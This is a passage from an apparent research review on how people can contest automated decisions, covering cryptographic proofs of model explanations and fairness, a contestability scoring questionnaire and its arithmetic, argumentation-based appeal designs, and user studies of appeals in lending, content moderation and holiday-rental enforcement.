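BorderLIME is for applicants far from the threshold. The model may refuse every nearby variation of such an applicant's file, which leaves LIME with no change in the decision to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the file in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model at the nearest such point it finds. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as LIME's did, but they describe how the model treats a file that isn't the applicant's.

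The proof software can't handle ordinary decimals, so the researchers rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. A lender would have to use the rounded model for its real decisions too. Otherwise the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one that refused the applicant, and the difference could change the decision for someone who scored just below the threshold.

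### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the lender in the loan example adopts ExpProof. The applicant's computer confirms that the committed model refused her and that LIME identifies her debt-to-income ratio as the main reason. Both findings are true even though her file lists the ratio as 45 per cent when it is actually 38.

The proof might help her indirectly, because her computer can't check it without the exact file the lender used. The lender would have to send her the 45 per cent figure, and she might notice it. But the lender could show her the file without cryptography. ExpProof also assumes the customer supplies the file herself, whereas lenders get much of it from credit bureaus.

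Cryptography can at least preserve evidence of what the loan file contained. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a 2024 paper on certifying models in use, clients give the auditor commitments to their queries so that the provider can't alter its records before the audit. A similar commitment to each loan file would stop a lender from rewriting the file after a complaint.

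The explanation may also be a poor account of the decision. The proof shows that the linear model is close to the best one for those 300 variations, but even the best one may fit badly. An auditor could ask lenders to publish the fit's error, which they already have to calculate for the proof. That would expose bad explanations, though even a good LIME explanation is weak grounds for reversing a refusal.

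Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could commit to a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, and the lender's proofs would all be valid. They think preventing this requires a proof of how the lender trained the model. Researchers are working on such proofs for much larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Even a complete proof of training would only show that the lender followed a stated procedure with stated data, and the procedure or the data could be discriminatory.

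Steps outside the model can also affect the decision. A fraud check may have rejected the applicant before anyone calculated her score, or an employee may have overruled the model. The lender could also commit to several models and use a harsher one for some applicants, unless applicants can confirm that they all received the same commitment.

The same tools would help the applicant more if the lender used them after she objected. She could send the corrected ratio, and the lender could run the committed model on it and prove that her new score was, say, 0.61. This would give her what-if access without having to trust the lender's answers. The proof should also take less computation, because it would cover one output instead of 301.

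This kind of proof might also have helped the Houston teachers. SAS could have proved that a teacher's score followed from a committed formula and committed test results, without revealing either. That would have answered the complaint that nobody could check the calculation, but it would not have exposed a mistake in the test results.

### Proving that a hidden model treats groups alike

Instead of proving something about one explanation, a lender can prove something about the whole model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, do this for a common measure of fairness, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

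Δ = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

where ŷ = 1 means approval and s marks the group.

FairZK calculates an upper limit on how far apart the model's outputs for different groups can be. It uses the model's weights and some summary statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes and how widely incomes vary within each group. The weights determine how much each layer of a neural network can enlarge a difference between its inputs, and multiplying these effects through the layers gives the limit. The lender then proves that it calculated the limit correctly from the committed weights. This avoids running the hidden model on thousands of files and proving every output, which takes a very long time and covers only those files.

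The result holds for any population that fits the statistics, which could come from a census. If the lender's applicants don't resemble the people in the census, it may not hold for them. A high limit also doesn't show that a model is unfair, since the real difference could be much smaller.

A bigger problem for lending is that the limit applies to the groups' average scores, although Zhang and colleagues define fairness by approvals. If every woman scored 0.59 and every man 0.61, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a lender with a threshold of 0.60 would refuse all the women and approve all the men. An auditor should therefore ask for a proof about decisions at the lender's actual threshold.

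Zhang and colleagues' *FairZK* took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. They report that an earlier system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters. They estimate that another earlier method would need 343,000 seconds, or nearly four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. *FairProof* concerns individual fairness, meaning that similar people should get similar decisions, which is closer to what a person might complain about.

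### How large the models can be

Proofs of a model's outputs have improved very quickly since then. *DiFR* (2025) judged them impractical for language models in commercial use, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days to prove. (A token is a word or part of one.)

A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a processor designed for AI. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times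 as much processor time as running the model normally. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents, which is trivial next to the other costs of a mortgage application. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg intends them for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors.

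These systems prove a model's outputs, but none proves an explanation. If a lender used a language model as its classifier and described each applicant in 1,024 tokens, proving the outputs on LIME's 300 variations at FlashProve's speed would take about 47 minutes per applicant. The proofs would total about 5.6 GB unless someone found a way to combine them.

Both systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this isn't the model that companies run, and proposes checking random parts of the original computation instead. With Song's default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

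### Compared with giving a regulator the model

A lender could avoid most of this cryptography by giving a regulator its model. The regulator could then recalculate scores and explanations, try other explanation methods and change inputs, such as entering 38 in place of 45. It could also run ordinary fairness tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that almost all of these tests need the model and its training data. European data protection authorities already have the power to demand both.

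Having a copy of the model doesn't prove that the lender uses it, but a commitment can provide most of the missing evidence without a zero-knowledge proof. The lender would print the published commitment string in every decision letter, along with the applicant's score and file. The regulator would check its copy of the model against the string, collect a random sample of letters from applicants and recalculate their scores. A sample of 299 would be enough, as it is when an auditor replays past cases, but the lender couldn't cheat by recognising the files because the regulator would run the model.

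Zero-knowledge proofs let every applicant check her own case, even if the regulator is short of staff or never picks her letter. They may also help when the deployer is a government agency and people don't trust another agency to check it. But an applicant can't read a proof, so she has to trust the software that checks it. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and the code that runs all match. An independent auditor would have to check that software too. Another option is hardware that attests to which program it ran, though Song points out that this shifts trust to the chip maker.

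A regulator with the model and the loan applicant's appeal file would be more useful to her than ExpProof. The regulator could check her corrected score and find out what the lender did with her evidence, while ExpProof would only confirm that the lender had correctly explained a decision based on the wrong file.

There seems to be no public record of a lender, employer or public agency giving people such proofs with its decisions. ExpProof and FairZK are research systems, and Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Commercial products are starting to appear for language models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a company that has raised $20 million and labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

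## Questionnaires and scores for rating how contestable a system is

Cryptographic proofs cover what a model does, but not whether anyone reads an appeal or acts on it. An auditor can check this by asking about notices, channels and reviewers. Several research groups have written lists of questions for this purpose, and one has turned its list into a score.

### Design frameworks and question banks

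*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 publications and draws from them five features that a contestable system should have: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting or overriding decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also lists six practices for developers: anticipating harms before building, letting affected people argue over design choices, checking quality during development, monitoring the system after launch, training the people who use it, and accepting oversight by third parties.

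Some of this advice is specific enough for an auditor to use. For example, a second automated system could check the first one's decisions and send disagreements to a human. People should also be able to challenge decisions as a group, which would have suited the claimants in Michigan and Australia. But the framework is meant for designers, and it doesn't specify how much of each feature is enough. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 19 publications aren't based on tested methods, and they leave validating their own framework to later work.

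*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) collects 245 mostly yes-or-no questions for assessing the risks of AI projects. Only four concern contestability, compared with 57 on accountability. One of the four asks whether the organisation has planned or established a recourse process for clients who want to challenge a decision, so an organisation with only a plan could answer yes. Lee and colleagues warn that such questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and recommend asking for evidence as well.

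The questions were tried in interviews with eight early-stage projects at an Australian research organisation, and contestability came out as a relatively low risk. These were scientific projects, including one on drug discovery, so the result is weak evidence about lenders or benefit agencies.

### How the Contestability Assessment Score works

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score from 0 (no contestability) to 1 (the maximum). They reviewed 92 papers, using a language model to help extract definitions and criteria, and wrote a self-assessment questionnaire about eight properties of a system. The score is a weighted sum:

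CAS = Σ λₚ · sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ,

where sₚ is the system's marks for property p, sₚᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible mark, and λₚ is the property's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The main example is a hospital system that helps radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. It gives a yes-or-no prediction and a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. Clinicians can challenge its output, but patients have no appeal process and nobody tells them they have a right to object.

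| Property | Scale | Weight | Hospital's marks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0 none; 1 explanations added afterwards; 2 model explainable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0 nobody; 1 experts only; 2 broad access, including end users | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Five questions about logs, 0 to 2 each | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
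| Built-in safeguards | 0 none; 1 present | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0 static; 1 corrects single decisions; 2 keeps improving from feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0 none; 1 internal; 2 independent | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten yes-or-no questions | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5 | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
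| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The total is added up correctly but hard to defend, because a hospital whose patients can't challenge anything gets more than half the available marks. Over a fifth of its score comes from safeguards that Moreira and colleagues describe as "minimal". The scale for safeguards has only two values, so the hospital gets full marks on it for having any at all.

The two properties that concern explanations carry 0.37 of the score, compared with 0.19 for openness and ease together. Moreira and colleagues justify the order of the weights by arguing that some properties depend on others. For example, people may need an explanation before they can contest a decision. They don't derive the specific values, and they invite others to choose different ones that keep the same order.

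No question covers whether the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reverse a decision. This gap is surprising because the longer list of criteria requires that a challenge be able to change the outcome.

The ratings of explanation quality come from an existing questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. Its statements suit professionals better than applicants. One is about understanding the explanations "within the context of my work", and another mentions medical guidelines. None is about whether an explanation would help someone challenge a decision. The lowest rating for each statement is 1, so a system still gets 10 marks out of 50 if its users strongly disagree with every statement.

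### The three rated systems

Moreira and colleagues also score a bank's loan system and a news site's article recommendations. They assigned the marks themselves. They don't name the hospital, the bank or the news site, or describe how they examined the systems, so all three systems may be invented examples. They mark explanation quality "as rated by users" but don't report how many users there were or how they collected the ratings.

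For the bank and the news site, the printed totals don't match the sums of the rows above them, so the table shows both. The "most improved" version is the highest-scoring set of changes considered for each system.

| System | Who can challenge it | Printed score | Sum of the rows | Most improved, printed | Most improved, sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Clinicians | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
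| Bank | Applicants | 0.44 | 0.513 | 0.85 | 0.960 |
| News site | Nobody formally, though users can give feedback | 0.32 | 0.376 | 0.60 | 0.872 |

On either calculation, the hospital scores higher than the bank, although the bank's applicants can appeal and the hospital's patients can't. All three systems get one mark out of two for openness. Under the questionnaire's rules, a system gets one mark if only experts can contest its decisions and two if end users can. The bank should therefore get two, which would raise its score to 0.573 and put it ahead of the hospital.

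Other marks for the bank are just as uncertain. Moreira and colleagues first define safeguards as protection from retaliation or harm when people contest a decision, but in the questionnaire the term means protection from harmful decisions. They give the bank full marks for safeguards while noting that it has no explicit guarantee against retaliation. Under the first definition, it should get zero for safeguards, which would lower its overall score from 0.513 to 0.393. They also give it zero for adaptivity. In the questionnaire, that zero means the system can't even correct individual decisions, so the bank should get one mark if its appeals team can reverse refusals. With that mark and full marks for openness, the bank would score 0.623. The same short description of the bank can therefore justify several scores between 0.39 and 0.62.

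The hospital's improved score of 0.927 has similar problems. The table shows one mark for openness but adds the full 0.12, and adding half of that would make the total 0.867. The hospital also gains 0.15 because its explainability rating rises to "explainable by design", although none of the recommended changes would replace the neural network with a simpler model. If explainability and openness both stayed at one mark, the improved score would be 0.717.

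### Testing the score on systems nobody can challenge

Suppose a lender gets full marks for everything except openness and ease of contestation, where it gets zero. It has an interpretable model, excellent logs and an independent auditor, but it accepts no challenges from anyone. Its score is 1 − 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.81.

If there are no challenges, this lender can't protect people while they contest decisions or learn from challenges, so its safeguards and adaptivity should arguably be set to zero as well. That lowers its score to 0.59, which is still higher than the hospital's and the bank's.

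Different weights wouldn't fix this, because the first version of the lender scores above 0.75 and the second above 0.5 under any weights that keep the order Moreira and colleagues require. The problem comes from adding the properties together, which lets good marks for one make up for a zero on another. In a real challenge they often can't, since excellent logs don't help an applicant if the lender won't look at her evidence.

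Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test because its failings are well known. Its income averaging was easy to understand and people could appeal, so a generous rater could give it full marks for explainability and openness, which together would add 0.42 to its score. If the rater treated the successful appeals as corrections of single decisions, the agency's failure to stop averaging would lower the score by only 0.05.

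The score also gives little weight to what would help the applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong. The bank in the example uses LIME and gives reasons such as "high debt-to-income ratio", but only its compliance staff can see the logs. Opening the logs to applicants would let her find the 45 per cent figure, if the logs include her inputs, and would raise the bank's score by 0.012. Replacing the model with an interpretable one would raise the score by 0.15, but she might still not see the figure.

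Moreira and colleagues have a formal definition of contestability that is much stricter than their score:

Contest = α · X + β · S + γ · min SR(s).

X is 1 if every stakeholder can act on the explanation of every decision, and otherwise 0. S is 1 if every stakeholder could successfully challenge at least one decision, and otherwise 0. SR(s) is the success rate of challenges by stakeholder s, and the formula uses the lowest rate of any stakeholder. The hospital's patients can't challenge anything, so if their success rate counts as zero, all three terms are zero.

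Hardly any real system would satisfy the first condition of this definition, and a lender could raise the success rate by accepting weak challenges. But the definition includes what happens to the people who object, which the score leaves out.

### What a minimum on each item would change

An auditor could require a minimum score for each property before calculating a total. If the minimum were half marks on each of the eight properties, the lender that accepts no challenges would fail. The hospital would also fail because it scores two out of ten for ease of contestation, and the bank would fail on ease, adaptivity and explanation quality.

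A minimum of half marks would still be too low for openness. Moreira and colleagues describe a first set of improvements that would raise the hospital's score to 0.622 and give it at least half marks on everything, but its one mark for openness means that only experts can challenge decisions. The minimum for openness therefore has to be full marks, at least for systems that make decisions about individuals. Whether the hospital's most improved version would pass then depends on which of two conflicting figures for openness is wrong, the printed mark of 1 or the 0.12 added to the score.

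It would be better to set minimums only for what a challenge requires. A decision subject must be able to object, see the record and reach a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and the deployer must then act on the result. The questionnaire would need new questions about the reviewer and the remedy. Audits, logs and translations could still add to the score, but only for a system that had met the minimums.

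### Whether the score measures contestability

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on subjective assessments and may not suit every field. They suggest automating parts of the assessment and letting stakeholders help choose the weights. They add that systems that decide faster than people can react need other mechanisms, such as audits after the decision. They also expect the framework to need updating as requirements change.

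No published study seems to have tested whether different raters give the same system the same score, or whether people with good cases succeed more often against high-scoring systems. In 2026 Freiesleben and colleagues still saw no "systematic operationalization of contestability", meaning an agreed way to measure it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of 55 papers on AI evaluation, reports that coders agree reliably on questions whose answers are printed in a document, but not on questions that require judgement. If the same holds for contestability questionnaires, two auditors would probably agree on whether an appeal is free, but would be less likely to agree on whether a lender has "partially implemented" its error tracking.

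Experts can disagree widely even in their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's responses about mental health, and only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because the experts had different views of what such a system should do. People rating contestability could easily disagree for the same reason, for example over whether a hospital needs to let patients challenge a tool that only advises doctors.

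Validating the score would start with having several people rate the same real systems independently. Their agreement should be corrected for chance, since two people who answer yes-or-no questions at random will agree half the time. *Measurement Without Validity* notes that 26 of the 55 papers reported no such figure. The next step would be to compare the scores with outcomes, using appeal statistics or test cases with planted errors. If wrongly refused applicants did no better against lenders that score 0.9 than against lenders that score 0.4, the score would not be measuring contestability.

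### Building the challenge into the system

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues want to design systems that can take part in a dispute. Their paper, *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), lists four requirements: explanations, grounds for the challenge, interaction between the two sides, and a way for the system to correct the errors the challenger has shown.

In one example, a lender approves applicants who have been continuously employed, and counts a career break as an interruption. An applicant who learns this could reply that her employer encouraged the break for training. If she took parental leave, she could object to the rule that treats it as an interruption. She needs to know the rule to do that, but an explanation like LIME's might only tell her that career breaks counted against her. A regulator could object to the rule without referring to any particular applicant.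 The lender could respond by adding exceptions for training and parental leave.

Leofante and colleagues propose to handle such disputes with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments which support or attack one another and calculates which conclusions stand. They don't test a system, and they expect that building one from existing parts will take considerable engineering. They also set aside challenges to the input data as "trivial", because correcting the data doesn't require changing the model, but the applicant with the wrong debt-to-income ratio is disputing only the input data.

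*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and each link between arguments a weight. As an invented example, suppose "approve the loan" starts at 0.5. A steady job supports it with strength 0.8 and weight 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A high debt ratio attacks it with strength 0.9 and weight 0.8, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The balance is 0.40 − 0.72 = −0.32. Under one common method, a negative balance reduces the starting strength in proportion, so approval ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.34.

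Yin and colleagues study how to change the weights so that a conclusion reaches a desired strength. Their algorithm calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to each weight and adjusts the weights step by step. In the example, lowering the weight of the debt argument from 0.8 to about 0.44 would bring approval back to 0.5. They tested the algorithm on artificial networks of arguments that resemble recommender systems and neural networks, and it was effective at reaching the desired strengths.

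Adjusting the weights is a good way to fit film recommendations to somebody's taste, which is one of the paper's examples. But a refused loan applicant has to show that the lender ought to change its decision, and finding weights that approve her doesn't show this, because the algorithm can find such weights for almost anyone. If she instead corrected her debt ratio, and this reduced the strength of the debt argument from 0.9 to 0.4, approval would rise to 0.54 with the weights unchanged. An auditor should therefore check whether a successful challenge corrected the facts or changed the weights, since new weights may affect every other applicant.

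*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture for checking decisions against agreed norms, such as laws and the organisation's own policies. It works with any model because it relies only on inputs and outputs. The person appealing and a representative of the organisation take turns arguing, and the appeal ends when one of them has no strong enough reply.

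Suppose the representative tells someone that she can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. The representative then points out that her identity card shows she is 26. In this scheme, bare assertions are the weakest arguments and arguments from observed facts are generally the strongest. People can also argue that the lender applied the wrong norm or treated a similar applicant better.

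The two sides need a shared formal language and rules about which arguments outweigh others. In the loan example, someone would have to decide in advance whether an applicant's loan statement outweighs the credit bureau's entry. If the bureau's entry always took precedence, she would lose even when she was right. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may need to contest the list of permitted arguments itself.

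Their architecture is only a concept. If a lender built it and kept records of the exchanges, an auditor could see which argument decided each appeal and whether the lender answered the applicant's evidence. Most applicants would need help putting that evidence into a formal language. The help could come from software, which an auditor would also have to check, or from an employee, who could read the loan statement directly without translating it.

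## Experiments and interviews with the people affected

A lender can have a carefully designed appeal procedure that hardly any applicant understands or uses. Researchers have used experiments, interviews and workshops to study what people do with the reasons and appeals they are offered. The experiments mostly measure whether people feel fairly treated rather than whether they can spot a wrong decision and argue against it.

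In a satisfaction survey, the applicant in the loan example might rate a polite letter that didn't help her find the mistake in her file above a curt letter that came with a copy of the file. The polite letter might make her feel fairly treated and the curt one might annoy her, even though the copy would let her see the wrong figure.

### A refused loan in 24 versions

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, analysed answers from 267 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. The researchers varied four parts of the story at random:

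- Kim wanted the loan for a house or for a holiday.
- The bank gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval, or it only listed the information it had asked for.
- The system decided alone, or an employee checked the decisions it was unsure about.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again using the original information.

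Participants rated two kinds of fairness from −3 to 3. Informational fairness concerns how well the bank explained itself, and procedural fairness concerns how it reached the decision. The researchers measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error),

where SS_factor is the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, and SS_error is the variation that nothing in the experiment accounts for. Explanations had an effect of 0.22 on informational fairness, and the chance to appeal had an effect of 0.14 on procedural fairness. Both are large by the usual standards of psychology. Employee oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

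The result for appeals is partly true by definition. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness concerned whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and appeals affected the answers to that question far more than any other (0.46). They also made people feel that Kim had more of a voice, but the average ratings stayed negative:

| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | No appeal | Objection with new information | New decision by another person |
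|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim can influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The story didn't show whether the refusal was right, and participants didn't have to find a mistake or write an appeal. They knew only that an appeal existed, so a bank might get the same ratings for an appeal that never succeeds. They were also judging somebody else's refusal. Yurrita and colleagues chose this design because people tend to call a decision unfair when it goes against them, but they acknowledge that people might react differently to their own refusals. They report that participants were generally happy to endorse the refusal if the bank offered reasons and an appeal. This should worry an auditor, because participants might have endorsed a wrong refusal just as readily.

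The explanations don't seem to have made people more critical of the procedure. The appeal raised procedural fairness by about as much with an explanation as without one, and some participants thought the process couldn't be biased because an algorithm had carried it out. Counterfactual explanations came closer to what an applicant needs in a 2024 study by VanNostrand and others. According to *Two Means to an End Goal*, the study showed that these explanations led people to challenge a decision system by revealing inconsistencies in it.

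Before the main experiment, the loan researchers asked 58 people to pick the two of five explanations that would best show a refused applicant what information to use in a challenge. A counterfactual combined with a list of how much each factor counted got 29 per cent of the votes. A counterfactual alone got 17 per cent, slightly less than the 20 per cent an even split would give it. People were voting on what they expected to be useful, and nobody used any of the explanations in a challenge.

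In a later experiment, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented 223 people with a case in which officials used an algorithm to enforce a policy. The experiment varied the official's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how able and benevolent people thought the official was. A deployer could therefore make its reviews look better by describing the reviewer differently, without giving that person more time or authority.

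### What happens when people write appeals

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment about social media posts that a platform had taken down, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved people's views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or made people feel more in control.

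This seems to contradict the loan experiment, where participants only read that Kim could appeal. In the content moderation experiment, participants wrote appeals about hypothetical cases, and the outcome stayed unfavourable whatever they wrote. People may value the chance to appeal until they use it and lose. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also covered different decisions and asked different questions.

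The written appeals are more useful to an auditor than the ratings. People disputed the decision, but also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation, and to the system's inconsistency. Many asked for a human to review the case. A form that only lets people correct facts would exclude most of these objections.

Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, studied appeals that could succeed. They ran a four-month experiment in a picture-sharing Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Human moderators, not a classifier, had banned the people who appealed. Some could appeal by sending a message, as usual. Others, chosen at random, also had to answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules before a moderator would see the appeal.

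About 70 per cent of the people who got the questions gave up, including those who wrote 91.3 per cent of the appeals with toxic language. Moderators saw only 30 per cent of the appeals from the group that got the questions, but granted about as many as in the other group.

The extra questions therefore saved moderators a lot of work without reducing the number of successful appeals. The experiment can't show that only people with bad cases gave up, because some people with good cases may have dropped out while others used the questions to make a better argument. Moderators were also looking for signs that people had reflected on what they had done, and someone who did nothing wrong may do badly on that test.

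The experiment also shows how a success rate can mislead. Suppose 100 people start an appeal under each procedure and moderators grant 10 appeals in each group. The success rate among reviewed appeals is 10 per cent if moderators review all 100 and 33 per cent if they review only 30. An auditor should ask how many people started an appeal as well as how many appeals moderators reviewed.

None of these experiments gave people both right and wrong decisions and counted how many of the wrong ones they caught. VanNostrand's study came closest to measuring whether people could spot a problem, and the Reddit experiment measured whether they won. Neither shows how often someone with a good case recognises and proves it.

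### Letters about illegal holiday rentals

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest in four other countries. Each interview took place online in the summer of 2023 and lasted about an hour. The participants were evenly split between those who knew little, a moderate amount and a lot about AI.

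The case came from Amsterdam, where the city had designed a model to help staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. The model would estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal rental, and an official would then investigate. The city had not put the model into use by January 2024. Participants read a news item about such a system and then an invented letter addressed to them. The letter said the city had found their home to be an illegal rental and warned of a fine of up to €21,750 if the city had to act again. They had six weeks to object by telephone.

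Everyone wanted to know why the system had picked them out. An information sheet listed the features that had raised the risk score, starting with the street code (+3.87) and whether the person who reported the home was anonymous (+2.5). One participant wanted concrete reasons instead of numbers: "Tell me the things I have actually missed." An owner can respond to a concrete reason by showing a permit or proving that nobody stayed in the home on a particular date, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer a list of features like the street code.

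What people wanted to contest depended on their situation. If they had broken the rules, they would accept a warning that came with evidence. If they had a permit, they could show it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented the home out, because never having rented it is much harder to prove. Robodebt put people in a similar position when it made them disprove a debt. The letter in this study has the same flaw, because it invites recipients to explain "this violation" as if one had been established.

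Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to learn how the model worked, because they couldn't see how that would help them. Even some experts felt this way. The participants who saw uses for details of the model and its development had worked on AI fairness. They could question, for example, the weight given to a feature or how well the developers had tested the system. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that explanations should cover the reasons for building and using a system as well as its outputs. The interviews suggest that this material would mainly help advisers and campaigners, unless someone interprets it for everyone else.

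Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many also wanted an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. Huang and Grote propose a similar role for a case worker, but these participants wanted someone independent of the city. Participants thought they would have to act together to challenge the system itself, and one imagined a "small nerdy rebellion". They broadly agreed that it isn't the public's job to correct an AI system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to an unjustified warning.

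The study probably overstates how well prepared people would be. All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers gave them the information sheet. A few said they wouldn't otherwise have taken the time to look at it, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. In real life, the letter would have sent them to a website to find the same information.

### People who had lost posts and accounts

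*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined the experiences of users who had tried to recover content or accounts through the platforms' automated appeals. The users included activists, sex workers and sex educators. The study found loopholes in the appeals that left room for discrimination. It can't show how common such failures are, because people who quickly got their accounts back had less reason to take part.

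*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports on nine online workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed: racial minorities, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's experience. In their designs, participants asked for more representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion.

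The case of Lance Brown Eyes helps explain why they asked for representation. Facebook suspended his account because its automated check for false names flagged surnames like his, which are common among Native Americans. Facebook let him change his name back, but it kept suspending other people until the community went to the press. An auditor who counted his appeal as a success would be right about his account but would miss the fault in the system. Australia's benefits agency had treated successful appeals in much the same way.

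### What experts and organisations expect

*Two Means to an End Goal* reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, not with people affected by decisions. The researchers recruited the experts from European universities and public institutions, partly through their own contacts. In online sessions of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They then advised an imaginary welfare recipient flagged by an algorithm for possible fraud, and the agency that used the algorithm. The case was based on France's family benefits agency, whose model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

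The experts distinguished explaining how a system works from justifying how the agency uses it. A model can follow its rules exactly and still rest on a bad policy. One expert said the welfare recipient "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators counted against people like her and she could do little to change them. Several experts therefore thought collective challenges to patterns of decisions would achieve more than individual appeals.

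They were also more familiar with explanations than with contestability. Many put the cards about explanations into one group but spread the ways of contesting a decision, such as appeals, court action and audits, across several. Several did not know of the research on designing contestable systems. One warned that an agency that made its decisions properly contestable would be overwhelmed by requests. The Reddit experiment offers one way to reduce the load, but a welfare agency would have to be much more careful not to discourage people who depend on its payments from contesting decisions.

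Lyons and colleagues analysed submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation, which show what organisations understood by contestability at the time. The government had proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Of the 116 public submissions, 65 mentioned challenges, appeals or remedies. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability was valuable in itself or mainly a means to fairness and accountability.

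Most submissions described the same procedures that already existed for human decisions: an internal review, followed by an ombudsman, a regulator, a tribunal or a court. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability for human and automated decisions, and warned that a human who remade a decision could introduce bias. Adobe worried that internal reviews would burden small businesses. Only a few submissions discussed building into the system itself a way to challenge its decisions.

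Many respondents wanted the principles to have legal force, because a deployer could ignore a voluntary one. Some also pointed out that it is difficult for an individual to see discrimination from a single decision, and recommended independent oversight and audits. A group at the accounting firm KPMG argued that the burden of challenging decisions shouldn't fall only on victims, and the people in the holiday rental study later made a similar argument.

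Most of the submissions came from universities and businesses, and Lyons and colleagues caution that they don't represent the public. The submissions are better evidence of what organisations expected to offer than of what people needed.

### Testing a notice on the people who receive it

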